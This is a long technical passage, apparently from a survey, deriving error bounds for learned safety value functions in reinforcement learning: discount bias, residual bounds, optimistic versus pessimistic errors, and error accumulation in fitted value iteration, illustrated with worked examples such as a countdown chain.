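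V̂_i = min{ℓ_i, (1−γ)ℓ_i + γV̂_{i+1}} + e_i

A minimum is no larger than either of its entries, so two inequalities hold at every step:

V̂_i ≤ (1−γ)ℓ_i + γV̂_{i+1} + e_i

V̂_i ≤ ℓ_i + e_i

Pick any time t. Use the inequality containing V̂_{i+1} at steps 0 to t−1, substituting each into the one before, and finish with V̂_t ≤ ℓ_t + e_t. The result is

V̂_0 ≤ B_t + Σ_{i≤t} γ^i e_i

where B_t = (1−γ) Σ_{k<t} γ^k ℓ_k + γ^t ℓ_t

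B_t is the bracket in the stopping formula, the expected payoff if an opponent ends the episode at time t. Let t now be the time at which B_t is lowest on the greedy path, or the earliest such time if there are several. V_γ(s₀) is at least this lowest B_t, because V_γ is the best result over all sequences of actions and the greedy path is just one of them. Subtracting V_γ(s₀) from both sides gives

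V̂(s₀) − V_γ(s₀) ≤ Σ_{i≤t} γ^i e_i ≤ ε(1−γ^(t+1))/(1−γ)

If the lowest value is only approached and never reached, t is infinite and the limit returns to ε/(1−γ).

Usually the margins tell one roughly when the opponent would stop. Waiting one more step changes the payoff by

B_{t+1} − B_t = γ^(t+1)(ℓ_{t+1} − ℓ_t)

so the opponent gains by waiting only if the margin will fall. On a path whose margin never drops below its starting value, the best stopping time is 0 and the optimistic error is at most ε. If the margin falls for ten steps and then stays level, t is 10 and the limit is about 10.5ε at γ = 0.99.

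A similar argument applies to pessimistic errors, but along the path that is optimal for V_γ. The sum of residuals along this path ends at the first step where V̂ at the next state is at least the current margin. If V̂ is too low, that step comes later or never. At the state that transitions to itself with a residual of −ε, V̂ stays below the margin, so the sum has infinitely many terms and reaches the full ε/(1−γ).

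Ordinary rewards do not have this asymmetry. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that, for a fixed policy, the value error is exactly the discounted sum of the residuals at the states the policy visits. That sum does not stop early in either direction, because the Bellman equation for ordinary rewards has no minimum with a margin.

Using the sharper limit requires simulating the greedy path from the state in question, and the result applies only to the network that produced the path. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* points out, a small change in the values can completely change which action is best. Further training may therefore increase t even if it barely changes V̂.

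### A small residual at every state with the wrong sign

In the countdown chain the margin falls only at the moment of failure, so from k steps away the opponent stops at t = k. Suppose the residual is exactly +ε at every state. The inequalities are then equalities, and

V̂ = 1 − 2γ^k + ε(1−γ^(k+1))/(1−γ)

as long as the values stay below the margin. At γ = 0.99 and k = 50, the last term is 40.1ε. V_γ is −0.210 there, so a residual a little above 0.0052 is enough to make V̂ positive. The table shows the values for ε = 0.0053.

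| Steps to failure | V_γ | V̂ | Optimistic error | Limit from the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | −0.995 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| 10 | −0.809 | −0.753 | 0.055 | 0.530 |
| 25 | −0.556 | −0.434 | 0.122 | 0.530 |
| 40 | −0.338 | −0.159 | 0.179 | 0.530 |
| 50 | −0.210 | +0.003 | 0.213 | 0.530 |

The margins in this chain span a range of 2, and the residual is about 0.25% of that range. It is equally small at every state, so checking it state by state would not reveal an obvious error. The errors all have the same sign and accumulate backwards from the failure state. Within 50 steps, they are large enough that the network classifies a doomed state as safe.

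The general bound also accounts for this, but it is stricter than necessary. It guarantees a negative value at k = 50 only if 100ε < 0.210, or ε < 0.0021. The limit based on the stopping time allows ε to be about two and a half times as large. This limit cannot be improved for this chain, because a residual of +ε at every state reaches it exactly.

If the residual is −0.0053 everywhere instead, V̂ is 0.53 below V_γ at every state, including the failure state. This pessimistic error equals the general limit. The optimistic error comes near that limit only after many steps.

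### The same argument without a discount

At γ = 1 the general bound divides by zero and provides no limit. The argument along the greedy path does not need contraction, however. With the residual computed from the undiscounted equation, it gives, for every t,

V̂(s₀) ≤ ℓ_t + Σ_{i≤t} e_i

Suppose s₀ is unsafe. Every path from it then fails, including the greedy one. Let the margin on that path be −d after t steps. If V̂(s₀) is at least zero, the inequality becomes

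Σ_{i≤t} e_i ≥ d

So the network can classify an unsafe state as safe only if the residuals along its greedy path add up to at least the depth of the failure, d, which means at least one residual must be d/(t+1) or more. This bound applies directly to V₁, so it needs no extra term for discount bias.

For the countdown chain at k = 50, the depth is 1 and the path has 51 states, counting the failure state. A uniform residual must reach 1/51, about 0.0196, before the sign at k = 50 can be wrong. With γ = 0.99, a uniform residual of 0.0052 was enough, because discounting had already raised the exact solution from −1 to −0.21. The undiscounted residual includes that increase. If V̂ equals V_γ, its undiscounted residuals over the 50 states before failure add up to 0.79, which is the discount bias at k = 50.

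Rearranging the inequality also gives a guarantee for a controller that follows the greedy path. If no undiscounted residual exceeds ε, the margin after t steps is at least V̂(s₀) − (t+1)ε. With V̂(s₀) = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the controller cannot enter the failure set before step 500. If the backup takes the minimum over disturbances, the guarantee holds under any of them, because the value at the actual next state is never lower than that minimum.

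The guarantee is weakest for failures that are slow or shallow. Suppose the margin is a distance in metres and a vehicle will clip an obstacle by one centimetre after 200 steps. Residuals of 0.00005 metres at each step can add up to that centimetre and hide the collision, and a neural network is unlikely to be that accurate.

*CC-AOS* (2026) proves a related result for optimal stopping, the problem of deciding when to end a random process at the lowest cost. Its equation also takes a minimum, in this case between stopping now and continuing, and has no discount. With h steps remaining, the value error in either direction is at most the sum of the largest residual at each of the h stages. This bound holds because the method learns a separate function for each number of remaining steps and starts from an exact function at the end. A safety critic that uses one function for all time has no exact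 function to start from. Its pessimistic error is therefore unbounded at γ = 1, where any constant below the lowest margin has a residual of zero at every state.

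## What happens as the discount factor approaches one

Raising the discount factor γ brings the discounted value V_γ closer to the true safety value V₁. It also weakens the guarantee on the learned value V̂, because a Bellman residual of at most ε bounds the distance between V̂ and V_γ by ε/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches one. A good choice of γ depends on the size of both errors, the one from discounting and the one from learning, and on whether each makes a state look safer or less safe than it is.

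### Discounting makes states look safer

In the stopping formula for V_γ, each bracket is a weighted average of the margins up to some time, so it is never lower than the worst margin on the path. This is true of every path, including the one that is best for V₁, so V_γ ≥ V₁ at every state, which means discounting can overstate safety but never understate it.

The bias also falls as γ rises. A higher γ shifts weight in the backup from ℓ(s) to a minimum that is never above ℓ(s), so the backup can only fall. Since T preserves order, its fixed point can only fall too. The set of states with V_γ ≥ 0 therefore contains every safe state plus some doomed ones, and raising γ can only remove doomed ones.

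On the countdown chain, V_γ = 1 − 2γ^k with k steps to go, which is at least zero once γ^k ≤ 1/2.

| γ | Exact solution calls a doomed state safe from |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure |
| 0.99 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps |
| 0.999999 | 693,147 steps |

The chain is a hard case because its margin gives no warning. Adding up the changes in the bracket from one stopping time to the next gives

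B_t = ℓ₀ + Σ_{1≤i≤t} γ^i (ℓ_i − ℓ_{i−1})

so a drop in the margin counts for less the later it comes. Suppose the margin goes from +1 to −1 over 100 steps and γ is 0.99. If the whole drop comes at the last step, V_γ at the start is +0.27. If the margin falls by the same amount at every step, V_γ is −0.26, which has the right sign. Distance to a wall gives this kind of early warning, but a signal that only reports whether the system has failed does not.

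*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid* states a condition under which the sign is right, for a system that tries to reach a goal. The formula carries over with the failure set in place of the goal. Suppose no margin exceeds G, every failure is at least d deep, and failures happen within N steps. The bracket at the time of failure is then at most (1−γ^N)G − γ^N d, so V_γ is negative at every doomed state if, as *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires,

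γ^N/(1−γ^N) > G/d

With G = d = 1 this is γ^N > 1/2, the threshold for the countdown chain. A signed distance doesn't meet the condition on depth, because a path can enter an obstacle by an arbitrarily small amount. An engineer can enforce the condition by making the margin jump to −d inside the failure set.

Capping the positive margins also helps. With G = 0.01, d = 1 and γ = 0.99, the sign stays correct up to 459 steps before failure instead of 68. But safe states then have values of at most 0.01, so a pessimistic error of just over 0.01 makes all of them look unsafe. Multiplying the whole margin function by a constant does not help. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* notes that this multiplies the solution by the same constant, which leaves the sign unchanged.

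The bias can also change which action a controller picks. Suppose one action leads to a state with margin 0.1 where the system can stay forever, and another leads to the countdown chain 100 steps before failure. At γ = 0.99 the discounted values are 0.10 and 0.27, so a controller that follows V_γ exactly picks the action that ends in failure. It picks the safe action only if γ is above about 0.992.

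### Why some papers call the approximation conservative

Some papers describe this bias as if it went the other way. In *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) write that an earlier method "learns a conservative approximation to the viability kernel", the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. They say Hsu and colleagues extended this method to reach-avoid problems, so they probably mean the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues.

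Two states are enough to check the claim. State A has margin 1 and leads to state B, an absorbing failure with margin −0.005. At γ = 0.99,

V_γ(A) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.005) = 0.00505

so the exact solution calls A safe one step before it fails. A conservative approximation would never do this. With a failure of depth 1 instead, the same thing happens for any γ up to 1/2.

The claim is true of reach-avoid problems, which may be the source of the confusion. Hsu and colleagues prove that discounting errs only on the cautious side in those problems. Safety problems differ because they count an episode that ends before the system fails as safe, whereas reach-avoid problems count an episode that ends before the system reaches its target as unsuccessful.

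Early endings make the reach-avoid value cautious, in the sense that a positive value guarantees that the system reaches the target. Let V be the discounted value at a state outside the target, and suppose it is positive. The part of the equation for an episode that ends now contributes at most zero, so the part for an episode that continues, multiplied by γ, must be at least V. The value at the next state is then at least V/γ. As long as the system stays outside the target, the value grows by a factor of at least 1/γ at every step. Because the values are bounded, the system must eventually reach the target.

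Training can still make a safety value conservative by pushing it down. Li and colleagues do this for their own equation by subtracting a constant c from every backup, which lowers the solution by at least c and at most c/(1−γ). Subtracting c = 0.0027 from every backup of T at γ = 0.99 would lower V_γ by 0.27 throughout the countdown chain, just enough to correct the sign 100 steps before failure. It would also make a permanently safe state look unsafe if its margin were constant and below 0.27.

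### Choosing γ for a given residual

How large the bias can get depends on how late the worst margin comes. Suppose that every path meets its worst margin within H steps, and that no two margins differ by more than R. Take the path that is best for V_γ, and let t be the time of its worst margin. V_γ is at most the bracket B_t, which can exceed ℓ_t only because of the weight 1−γ^t on earlier margins. Since ℓ_t is at most V₁,

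V_γ − V₁ ≤ (1−γ^H)R ≤ H(1−γ)R

Adding the residual bound gives a limit on the total error:

|V̂ − V₁| ≤ ε/(1−γ) + H(1−γ)R

One term falls as γ rises and the other grows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the sum is smallest at

1−γ = √(ε/(HR))

where it equals 2√(εHR). For ε = 0.0001, H = 100 and R = 2, the best γ is about 0.9993 and the limit on the error is 0.28. The table uses the slightly tighter expression (1−γ^H)R for the bias.

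| γ | Limit from the residual | Limit on the bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.268 | 1.278 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| 0.9993 | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.278 |
| 0.9999 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 1.020 |

Even at the best γ, a residual of 1/20,000 of the margin range leaves a possible error of 14% of that range. The possible error scales with the square root of the residual, so halving the error requires cutting the residual to a quarter.

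The sum is too cautious, however, because the two errors do not add up in the same direction. V_γ is never below V₁, so the bias cannot make a pessimistic error worse:

V₁ − V̂ ≤ ε/(1−γ)

For optimistic errors, the inequality along the greedy path from the last section applies. Stopping at the worst margin on that path gives

V̂ − V₁ ≤ (1−γ^H)R + (H+1)ε

At γ = 0.9993 these limits are 0.143 and 0.145, so the error is at most about 0.15, not 0.28. Raising γ further tightens the optimistic limit towards (H+1)ε, which is 0.0101 here, and loosens only the pessimistic limit. If the main concern is calling doomed states safe, it therefore makes sense to raise γ as far as the added pessimism is tolerable.

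H. Chen and colleagues state that the discounted solution recovers the undiscounted value as γ approaches one. This holds at each state for a fixed policy, the case they consider, because each bracket B_t then tends to ℓ_t. But the rate of convergence can differ between states. On a countdown chain of unlimited length, the largest bias is 2 for every γ below one, because there are always states far enough from failure. If a controller can choose a countdown of any length at the start, V_γ at the starting state is 1 for every γ below one, although V₁ is −1.

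### Why low discount factors work in Tetris

For ordinary rewards, a γ well below the natural one can give better results. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) split the loss into a discount error and an approximation error, much as above. In an example whose true discount factor was 0.9, their bound on the total loss was smallest at a γ of about 0.8. They also trained a Tetris player by approximate value iteration. The natural discount factor in Tetris is 1, since a line removed late counts as much as one removed early. The player removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

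Petrik and Scherrer do not think that the bounds fully explain this. In a two-state example at γ = 0.999, the bound based on the Bellman residual was 1,000 times the true error, because it is calculated as if the system kept returning to every state. The limit on optimistic errors above avoids this by counting only the steps up to the worst margin. They prefer the explanation that rewards in Tetris are sparse, with a line removed every 2.5 moves on average, while approximation errors occur at every move, so a lower γ removes more error than reward.

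Safety values lack this advantage. Tetris lines come at a fairly steady rate, so a player who does well over the next ten moves will probably do well later. A safety value may depend on a single event at the end of the path, and on the countdown chain the next ten margins give no information about that event. The Tetris result also concerns how well the resulting policy plays, which only requires the values to rank actions correctly, whereas a safety test needs the sign to be right.

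### Shortening the time step

γ also moves towards one when the time step gets shorter, but the consequences are different. Write γ = exp(−κΔt), where κ is the discount rate per second and Δt the time step. For short steps, 1−γ is about κΔt. A smooth network changes little in one short step, so its residual shrinks in proportion to Δt as well. If the residual is at most ρ per second, it is at most about ρΔt per step, and the bound becomes

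ε/(1−γ) ≈ ρΔt/(κΔt) = ρ/κ

in which the time step has cancelled. The table compares two ways to reach γ = 0.999 with a residual of 0.01 per second.

| | γ | Residual per step | Bound on distance to V_γ | Countdown sign wrong from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.1, Δt = 0.1 s | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.9 s before failure |
| κ = 0.01, Δt = 0.1 s | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 69 s |
| κ = 0.1, Δt = 0.01 s | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 6.9 s |

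Lowering κ lengthens the value's horizon and weakens the bound, but shortening the step does neither. A longer task changes neither γ nor the residual bound, but failures can then occur beyond the 6.9 seconds.

Shortening the time step while keeping γ fixed changes κ. At γ = 0.99, the value on the countdown chain has the wrong sign at states 69 or more steps before failure. That threshold is 6.9 seconds before failure with 0.1-second steps, but only 0.69 seconds with 0.01-second steps. A residual is also hard to interpret without the time step, because testing the same smooth network with steps ten times shorter makes its residual about ten times smaller without making the network more accurate.

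The scaling fails where V̂ lies above the margin ℓ, because the residual there is at least V̂ − ℓ, however short the step. Replacing V̂ by the smaller of V̂ and ℓ before testing fixes this. The replacement cannot increase the distance to V_γ, because V_γ never exceeds ℓ. Jumps in the learned value cause a similar problem, since a single short step can cross them.

*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj et al., 2026) derives an identity that links the Bellman residual for short steps to the residual of the corresponding continuous-time differential equation. The paper uses a running cost instead of a worst margin, but in both settings the residual per step has to shrink faster than the step itself for the residual per second to go to zero.

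Shorter steps require more computation. Each round of value iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most exp(−κΔt), so ten times as many steps per second means about ten times as many rounds. El-Hajj and colleagues reduce the computation by using two step lengths. Their simulator moves the system in steps of 0.01 seconds, but each Bellman update covers 0.1 seconds and takes the lowest discounted margin over that interval. With their discount rate of 1 per second, γ is then 0.905 and the factor 1/(1−γ) is 10.5. (Their parameter table lists γ as 0.9512, which would correspond to a rate of 0.5.) The controller must then hold each action for the full 0.1 seconds.

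### Zero residual at γ = 1

At γ = 1, even a zero residual does not determine the value. As the opening section explained, any constant below the lowest margin solves the undiscounted safety equation, and every false solution is too pessimistic. False solutions can also look reasonable. For example, if a robot can stay safe forever in either of two rooms with no door between them, a function that is right in one room and far too low in the other satisfies the equation everywhere.

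In the binary version of Castellano and colleagues, states outside the region that a solution marks as safe also cannot reach that region. The two rooms together form such a region, and so does either room alone. All of these solutions satisfy the equation, so the algorithm needs some states already known to be safe. Castellano and colleagues observed that including these states in the training data helped to prevent a collapse to the solution that marks every state as unsafe.

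Their algorithm retrains the network until its rounded labels satisfy the equation on every recorded transition. Rounding prevents small errors from accumulating along a path as they do with a continuous value. On the countdown chain, a state can be wrongly labeled "safe" only if at least one state's label differs from its successor's. The data may not include that state, however, so the labels can satisfy the equation on every recorded transition and still violate it elsewhere.

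Problems of reaching a target have false solutions in the dangerous direction. Let r(s) be positive inside the target and negative outside. The undiscounted equation for reaching it is

V(s) = max{r(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

If r never exceeds 1, the constant 1 solves this equation at every state. That solution implies that the system can reach the target from any state, even a state it can never leave. The equation allows this because each state's value only has to match the next state's value, and r never has to equal 1 at any state.

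Discounting rules this out, because the value would have to grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step. But when γ is near 1, the required growth is tiny, and a small residual can make up for its absence. Consider a safe state that the system never leaves, with r = −1. In the discounted reach-avoid equation, a constant residual e gives this state the value −1 + e/(1−γ), so a residual of 1−γ is enough to make the value zero and the state a predicted success. That residual is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.9999, the discount factor Hsu and colleagues used in a simple two-dimensional reach-avoid task. Errors of this kind might explain some of the false successes in their experiments.

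The Bellman equation for an ordinary control problem can also have several solutions. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that for linear systems with n continuous state variables it has at least (2n choose n) solutions, or 20 for three variables. The discounted safety equation has only one bounded solution, so a network with bounded output avoids this problem.

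### When to stop value iteration

A natural rule is to stop value iteration when a round barely changes the values. This is a test of the Bellman residual, because V_{j+1} is T applied to V_j, so the change V_{j+1} − V_j is the residual of V_j with its sign reversed. With a discount factor γ below one, the rule bounds the error, but the bound grows as γ approaches one. If the last round changed no value by more than δ, the new values are within γδ/(1−γ) of V_γ, which is 99δ at γ = 0.99.

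Without a discount, a small Bellman residual does not limit the error in the value. Suppose a satellite cannot correct its orbit and its margin falls by 0.0001 per step from +1 to −1, where it stays. Value iteration starts from V = ℓ, and after j rounds V is the margin j steps ahead. Each round lowers the value at the starting state by 0.0001 and changes no other state's value by more, so it takes 20,000 rounds to reach the starting state's true value of −1. A rule that stops at changes below 0.001 would stop after the first round, with a value of 0.9999 at that state.

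Random failures can have the same effect. Suppose a state with margin 1 has a 0.001 probability at each step of moving to an absorbing failure state with margin −1, and otherwise stays where it is. If the backup averages over next states before taking the minimum, the value after j rounds is −1 + 2 × 0.999^j. The first round lowers the value by only 0.002, but the total drop approaches 2 as the rounds continue.

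Interval iteration replaces this rule with a sounder one by computing two sequences of values, one that starts above the true solution and falls, and another that starts below and rises. The true value lies between them, so when they are close together, both are close to it. For the safety equation, V = ℓ is a valid upper start. The obvious lower start, a constant equal to the lowest margin, does not work because it already solves the equation and so never rises.

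A better way to start from below is to use a region where the system is known to be able to stay forever. V starts at the lowest margin in the region for states inside it, and at the lowest margin anywhere for all other states. These values are never above V₁, and T cannot lower them, so repeated updates raise them at states from which the system can safely reach the region. Like the safe data used by Castellano and colleagues, the known safe region supplies the information that the undiscounted equation leaves out.

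*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) points out that a discount makes the starting point of value iteration less important, because the error from a wrong start shrinks over time. But the guaranteed time to halve that error rises from 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 to 6,932 at γ = 0.9999. These numbers match the table for the countdown chain because both count the steps γ^k takes to fall to one half. Raising γ enough to recognise a distant failure therefore also slows the guaranteed correction of a bad start.

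### Discounts that preserve the sign

The bias in V_γ comes from averaging early margins with late ones. The alternative discount of El-Hajj and colleagues, mentioned in the opening section, takes the minimum of γ^t ℓ_t instead and so keeps the right sign. For a safety problem its equation is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γ max over actions of V(next state)}

The update is still a contraction with factor γ, by the same proof as for T, and there is no need to increase γ towards one to remove a bias.

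Over an infinite horizon, however, every safe state has a value of exactly zero. Li and colleagues prove for a closely related equation that the value is never positive and is zero only at safe states, so only a strictly negative value indicates danger. A rule that treated zero as unsafe, which is harmless for many other value functions, would reject every state. The running-cost value in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* has the same flat region at zero, which makes its sign hard to certify from an error bound.

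A doomed state k steps from a failure of depth 1 has the value −γ^k, which the residual bound can distinguish from zero only if γ^k exceeds ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.0001, this condition holds up to 458 steps before failure at γ = 0.99 and up to 2,301 steps at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9999 the bound is 1, which is too large to distinguish any doomed state from a safe one. So some intermediate γ lets the bound detect doomed states furthest from failure, even though the exact solution has no bias.

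Another option is to give safe states positive values and doomed states a value of zero. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value of a deterministic policy is β^N if it safely reaches a known base set after N steps, and zero if it never does, where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.99, a state 500 steps from the base set has a value of about 0.007. A small error can therefore make a distant safe state look unsafe, or a doomed state look safe.

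A finite horizon keeps the value of a safe state from being discounted to zero. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a finite horizon, so its method doesn't need a discount to converge, but it offers the sign-preserving discount as an option to give a denser training signal. With a horizon of 100 steps, γ = 0.99 and a margin that stays above 0.1, the value is at least 0.1 × 0.366 = 0.037. However, the value then covers only those 100 steps, and the network must take time as an extra input.

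A lower γ can also make the value function smoother, which matters because testing at sampled states requires a limit on how fast the residual changes between them. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the value changes if γ times L is below one, where L is the most by which a single step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. If that distance can grow by up to 5% per step, γ has to be below 0.952 for their proof to apply. El-Hajj and colleagues find a similar condition in continuous time. With γ closer to one, neither result rules out a very steep value function.

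El-Hajj and colleagues tested their equation on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the boundary of the learned unsafe set closely matched an undiscounted reference solution. The car moved at 1 metre per second, with a turning radius of 1 metre and an obstacle radius of 0.5 metres, so a car that could no longer avoid the obstacle was less than a second from hitting it. This made the test fairly easy in one respect, because at a discount rate of 1 per second, discounting reduced the value by less than 60% in that time. But the test also demanded high accuracy, because the margin inside the obstacle never fell below −0.025. With an error bound of 10.5 times the residual, a uniform residual of 0.0024 would have been enough for the bound to exceed the magnitude of every negative value in the problem.

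## How errors build up over rounds of fitted value iteration

The residual bound applies to a finished network, however it came about. Most safety critics come out of many rounds of training, and each round adds its own error to what remains of the earlier ones. Fitted value iteration is the simplest form of such training. Starting from a function V₀, round k works as follows:

1. Choose N states in the region of interest.
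2. At each of them, simulate one step for every action and compute the backup TV_k from the current function V_k.
3. Fit a new function V_{k+1} to these N numbers, usually by least squares.
4. Start the next round with V_{k+1} in place of V_k.

If transitions are random, step 2 simulates M next states for each action and averages over them. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, point out that the highest of several noisy averages tends to exceed the true maximum. This optimistic bias recurs in every round. Suppose success counts as 1, failure as 0, and each of two actions succeeds half the time. The true maximum is 0.5, but the expected value of the higher average is 0.75 with one sample per action, about 0.528 with 100, and about 0.509 with 1,000.

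### The sum over rounds

The fitting error of round k is the difference between the new function and the backup it should match:

f_k(s) = V_{k+1}(s) − (TV_k)(s)

In deep Q-learning this is the error inside the loss if V_k is the frozen target network. Since V_γ = TV_γ,

V_{k+1} − V_γ = f_k + (TV_k − TV_γ)

and the contraction property gives ‖V_{k+1} − V_γ‖ ≤ ‖f_k‖ + γ‖V_k − V_γ‖. Applying this K times yields

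‖V_K − V_γ‖ ≤ ‖f_{K−1}‖ + γ‖f_{K−2}‖ + … + γ^{K−1}‖f₀‖ + γ^K ‖V₀ − V_γ‖

If no fitting error exceeds φ at any state, the errors add up to at most φ/(1−γ), the same bound as for a residual of φ. But each round multiplies the older errors by γ, so later errors count more. The table compares two runs of 1,000 rounds with the same fitting errors in opposite order, leaving out whatever remains of the initial error.

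| Largest fitting error per round | Limit at γ = 0.99 | Limit at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for 500 rounds, then 0.001 | 0.106 | 5.13 |
| 0.001 for 500 rounds, then 0.01 | 0.994 | 5.34 |

At γ = 0.99, the final error depends almost entirely on errors in the late rounds, so large samples and careful fits are most useful there. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) likewise finds that the effect of early errors decays exponentially for ordinary rewards. At γ = 0.9999, the decay is too slow for 1,000 rounds to make much difference, and both limits are useless if margins lie between −1 and 1. If a run raises γ partway through, V₀ should be the network at the time of the last change, and K should count only the rounds after it.

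The inequality can also be used to estimate how large the fitting errors must have been, given a measured value error. Solanki and colleagues trained a network on their running-cost problem with γ ≈ 0.951 and compared it with a grid solution. The largest difference was about 0.101 and the mean about 0.022. The factor 1/(1−γ) is 20.5, so if the grid solution was accurate and the initial error had become negligible, at least one round must have had a fitting error of at least 0.005 at some state.

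### Optimistic errors fade faster

Optimistic and pessimistic errors also behave differently from round to round. At a state where the system stays forever, the next backup removes an optimistic error but only multiplies a pessimistic one by γ.

The argument along the greedy path extends this to moving systems. Start at s₀ and choose the first action using V_{K−1}, the next using V_{K−2}, and so on. If B_t, the payoff for stopping at time t, is lowest on this path at a time t below K, then

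V_K(s₀) − V_γ(s₀) ≤ f_{K−1}(s₀) + γ f_{K−2}(s₁) + … + γ^t f_{K−1−t}(s_t)

Only errors from the last t+1 rounds can make s₀ look too safe. For example, if the margin on the path falls for ten steps and then stays level, errors made more than eleven rounds ago cannot have this effect. Pessimistic errors from any round can still make s₀ look less safe than it is.

### Rounds that never finish

Deep learning programs rarely finish fitting the network to one set of targets before computing new ones. El-Hajj and colleagues list an algorithm that recomputes the targets from the current network before every gradient step. In their experiments, they ran 200,000 such steps with 16,384 states per step.

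Suppose each update to a lookup table moves every value a fraction α of the way to its backup and then adds an error of at most η. Each update can multiply the old error by as much as 1−α(1−γ), so the errors can add up to η/(α(1−γ)). With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 10,000η, and an old error can take about 6,900 updates to halve. If η shrinks in proportion to α, as it does when the error comes from slightly wrong targets, the total is no worse than with full updates (α = 1). This is only a rough guide for a neural network, where an update at one state also changes the values at others.

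### Fitting errors that grow

The sum over rounds doesn't limit the size of the fitting errors, which can be large even if the network can represent V_γ exactly. Munos and Szepesvári recall examples by Baird and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the approximator can represent the exact solution, but the iteration still diverges.

The same thing can happen with the safety operator. Let state A lead to state B, where the system stays, and let both margins be 0, so that V_γ = 0 at both states. Suppose the fitted function has the value θ at A and 2θ at B, so θ = 0 gives the exact solution. If θ is negative, the backup at both states is 2γθ, and the least-squares fit multiplies θ by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.99, an initial θ of −0.01 becomes about −55 after 50 rounds. If θ starts at +0.01 instead, both backups are 0 and the first fit is exact. Limiting the output to the range of the margins would stop the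 growth, but both values would stay near the lower limit, and the network would classify two safe states as unsafe.

The relevant property of a set of functions F is therefore whether it can fit the backup of each of its members. Munos and Szepesvári measure this with the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest distance from the backup TV of any function V in F to the nearest function in F. In the two-state example, this error is infinite even though the distance from F to V_γ is zero.

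### The loss of the greedy policy

Let π be the greedy policy, which follows the greedy path of V̂ from every state, and let V^π be its discounted safety value. Even a fairly accurate V̂ can produce a much worse V^π.

Let T^π be the safety operator with π's action in place of the maximum. It is also a contraction with factor γ, its fixed point is V^π, and T^πV̂ = TV̂ because π is greedy. Suppose that V̂ is within δ of V_γ everywhere. Then

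V_γ − V^π = (TV_γ − TV̂) + (T^πV̂ − T^πV_γ) + (T^πV_γ − T^πV^π)

≤ γδ + γδ + γ‖V_γ − V^π‖

so the loss is at most 2γδ/(1−γ). Xie and Jiang credit Singh and Yee with the corresponding result for ordinary rewards. With δ = φ/(1−γ) from the sum over rounds, the limit becomes the classical

‖V_γ − V^π‖ ≤ 2γφ/(1−γ)²

The first factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from errors that accumulate over rounds of training. The second comes from a policy that can make a small mistake at every step. For example, a robot moves along a corridor with 51 doors. At each door it can enter a room and stay there or go on to the next door, but at the last door it must enter the room. The corridor has margin 1, the first room has margin 0.5, and each further room has 0.02 less than the one before. The last room therefore has margin −0.5, which is a failure. Without discounting, the robot should enter the first room. But if V̂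 is 0.01 too low in every room and 0.01 too high at every door, entering the room and going on to the next door look equally good. If the robot breaks ties by staying in the corridor, it passes 50 doors and ends in the last room, where its margin is 1 lower than in the first room, even though V̂ is off by only 0.01.

V̂ in this example has a residual of 0.02 at every door before the last. If the residual of the final network is known to be at most ε everywhere, the bound on policy loss has one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ). V̂ has the same residual under T^π as under T, so it lies within ε/(1−γ) of both V^π and V_γ, which therefore differ by at most 2ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.0001 allows a policy loss of up to 0.02, compared with 1.98 for fitting errors of the same size.

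Fitted value iteration controls the fitting errors but may leave the residual much larger. Xie and Jiang report that the squared factor is tight for ordinary rewards, by a result of Scherrer and Lesner. They also report, citing Munos, that it drops to a single factor if the iteration happens to converge. This is because the fitting error is the residual once V_{k+1} = V_k.

### When training controls only an average

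These bounds all depend on the largest fitting error at any state, but least squares minimizes the average squared error over states sampled from the training distribution μ. A fit can therefore be far off at a few states, and if many paths lead to those states, the next rounds spread the error to many others.

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, and the later work with Szepesvári bound this effect for ordinary rewards. Munos and Szepesvári describe the crucial step as replacing the Bellman operator, which is nonlinear, by linear operators that follow one policy at a time. The safety operator has an extra minimum, but the contraction proof already contains what is needed:

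|TV − TV'|(s) ≤ γ max over actions of |V − V'|(next state)

The value error at s is therefore at most the newest fitting error there plus γ times the older value error at one particular next state. Repeating this gives a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on with

|V_K − V_γ|(s₀) ≤ |f_{K−1}(s₀)| + γ|f_{K−2}(s₁)| + … + γ^K |V₀ − V_γ|(s_K)

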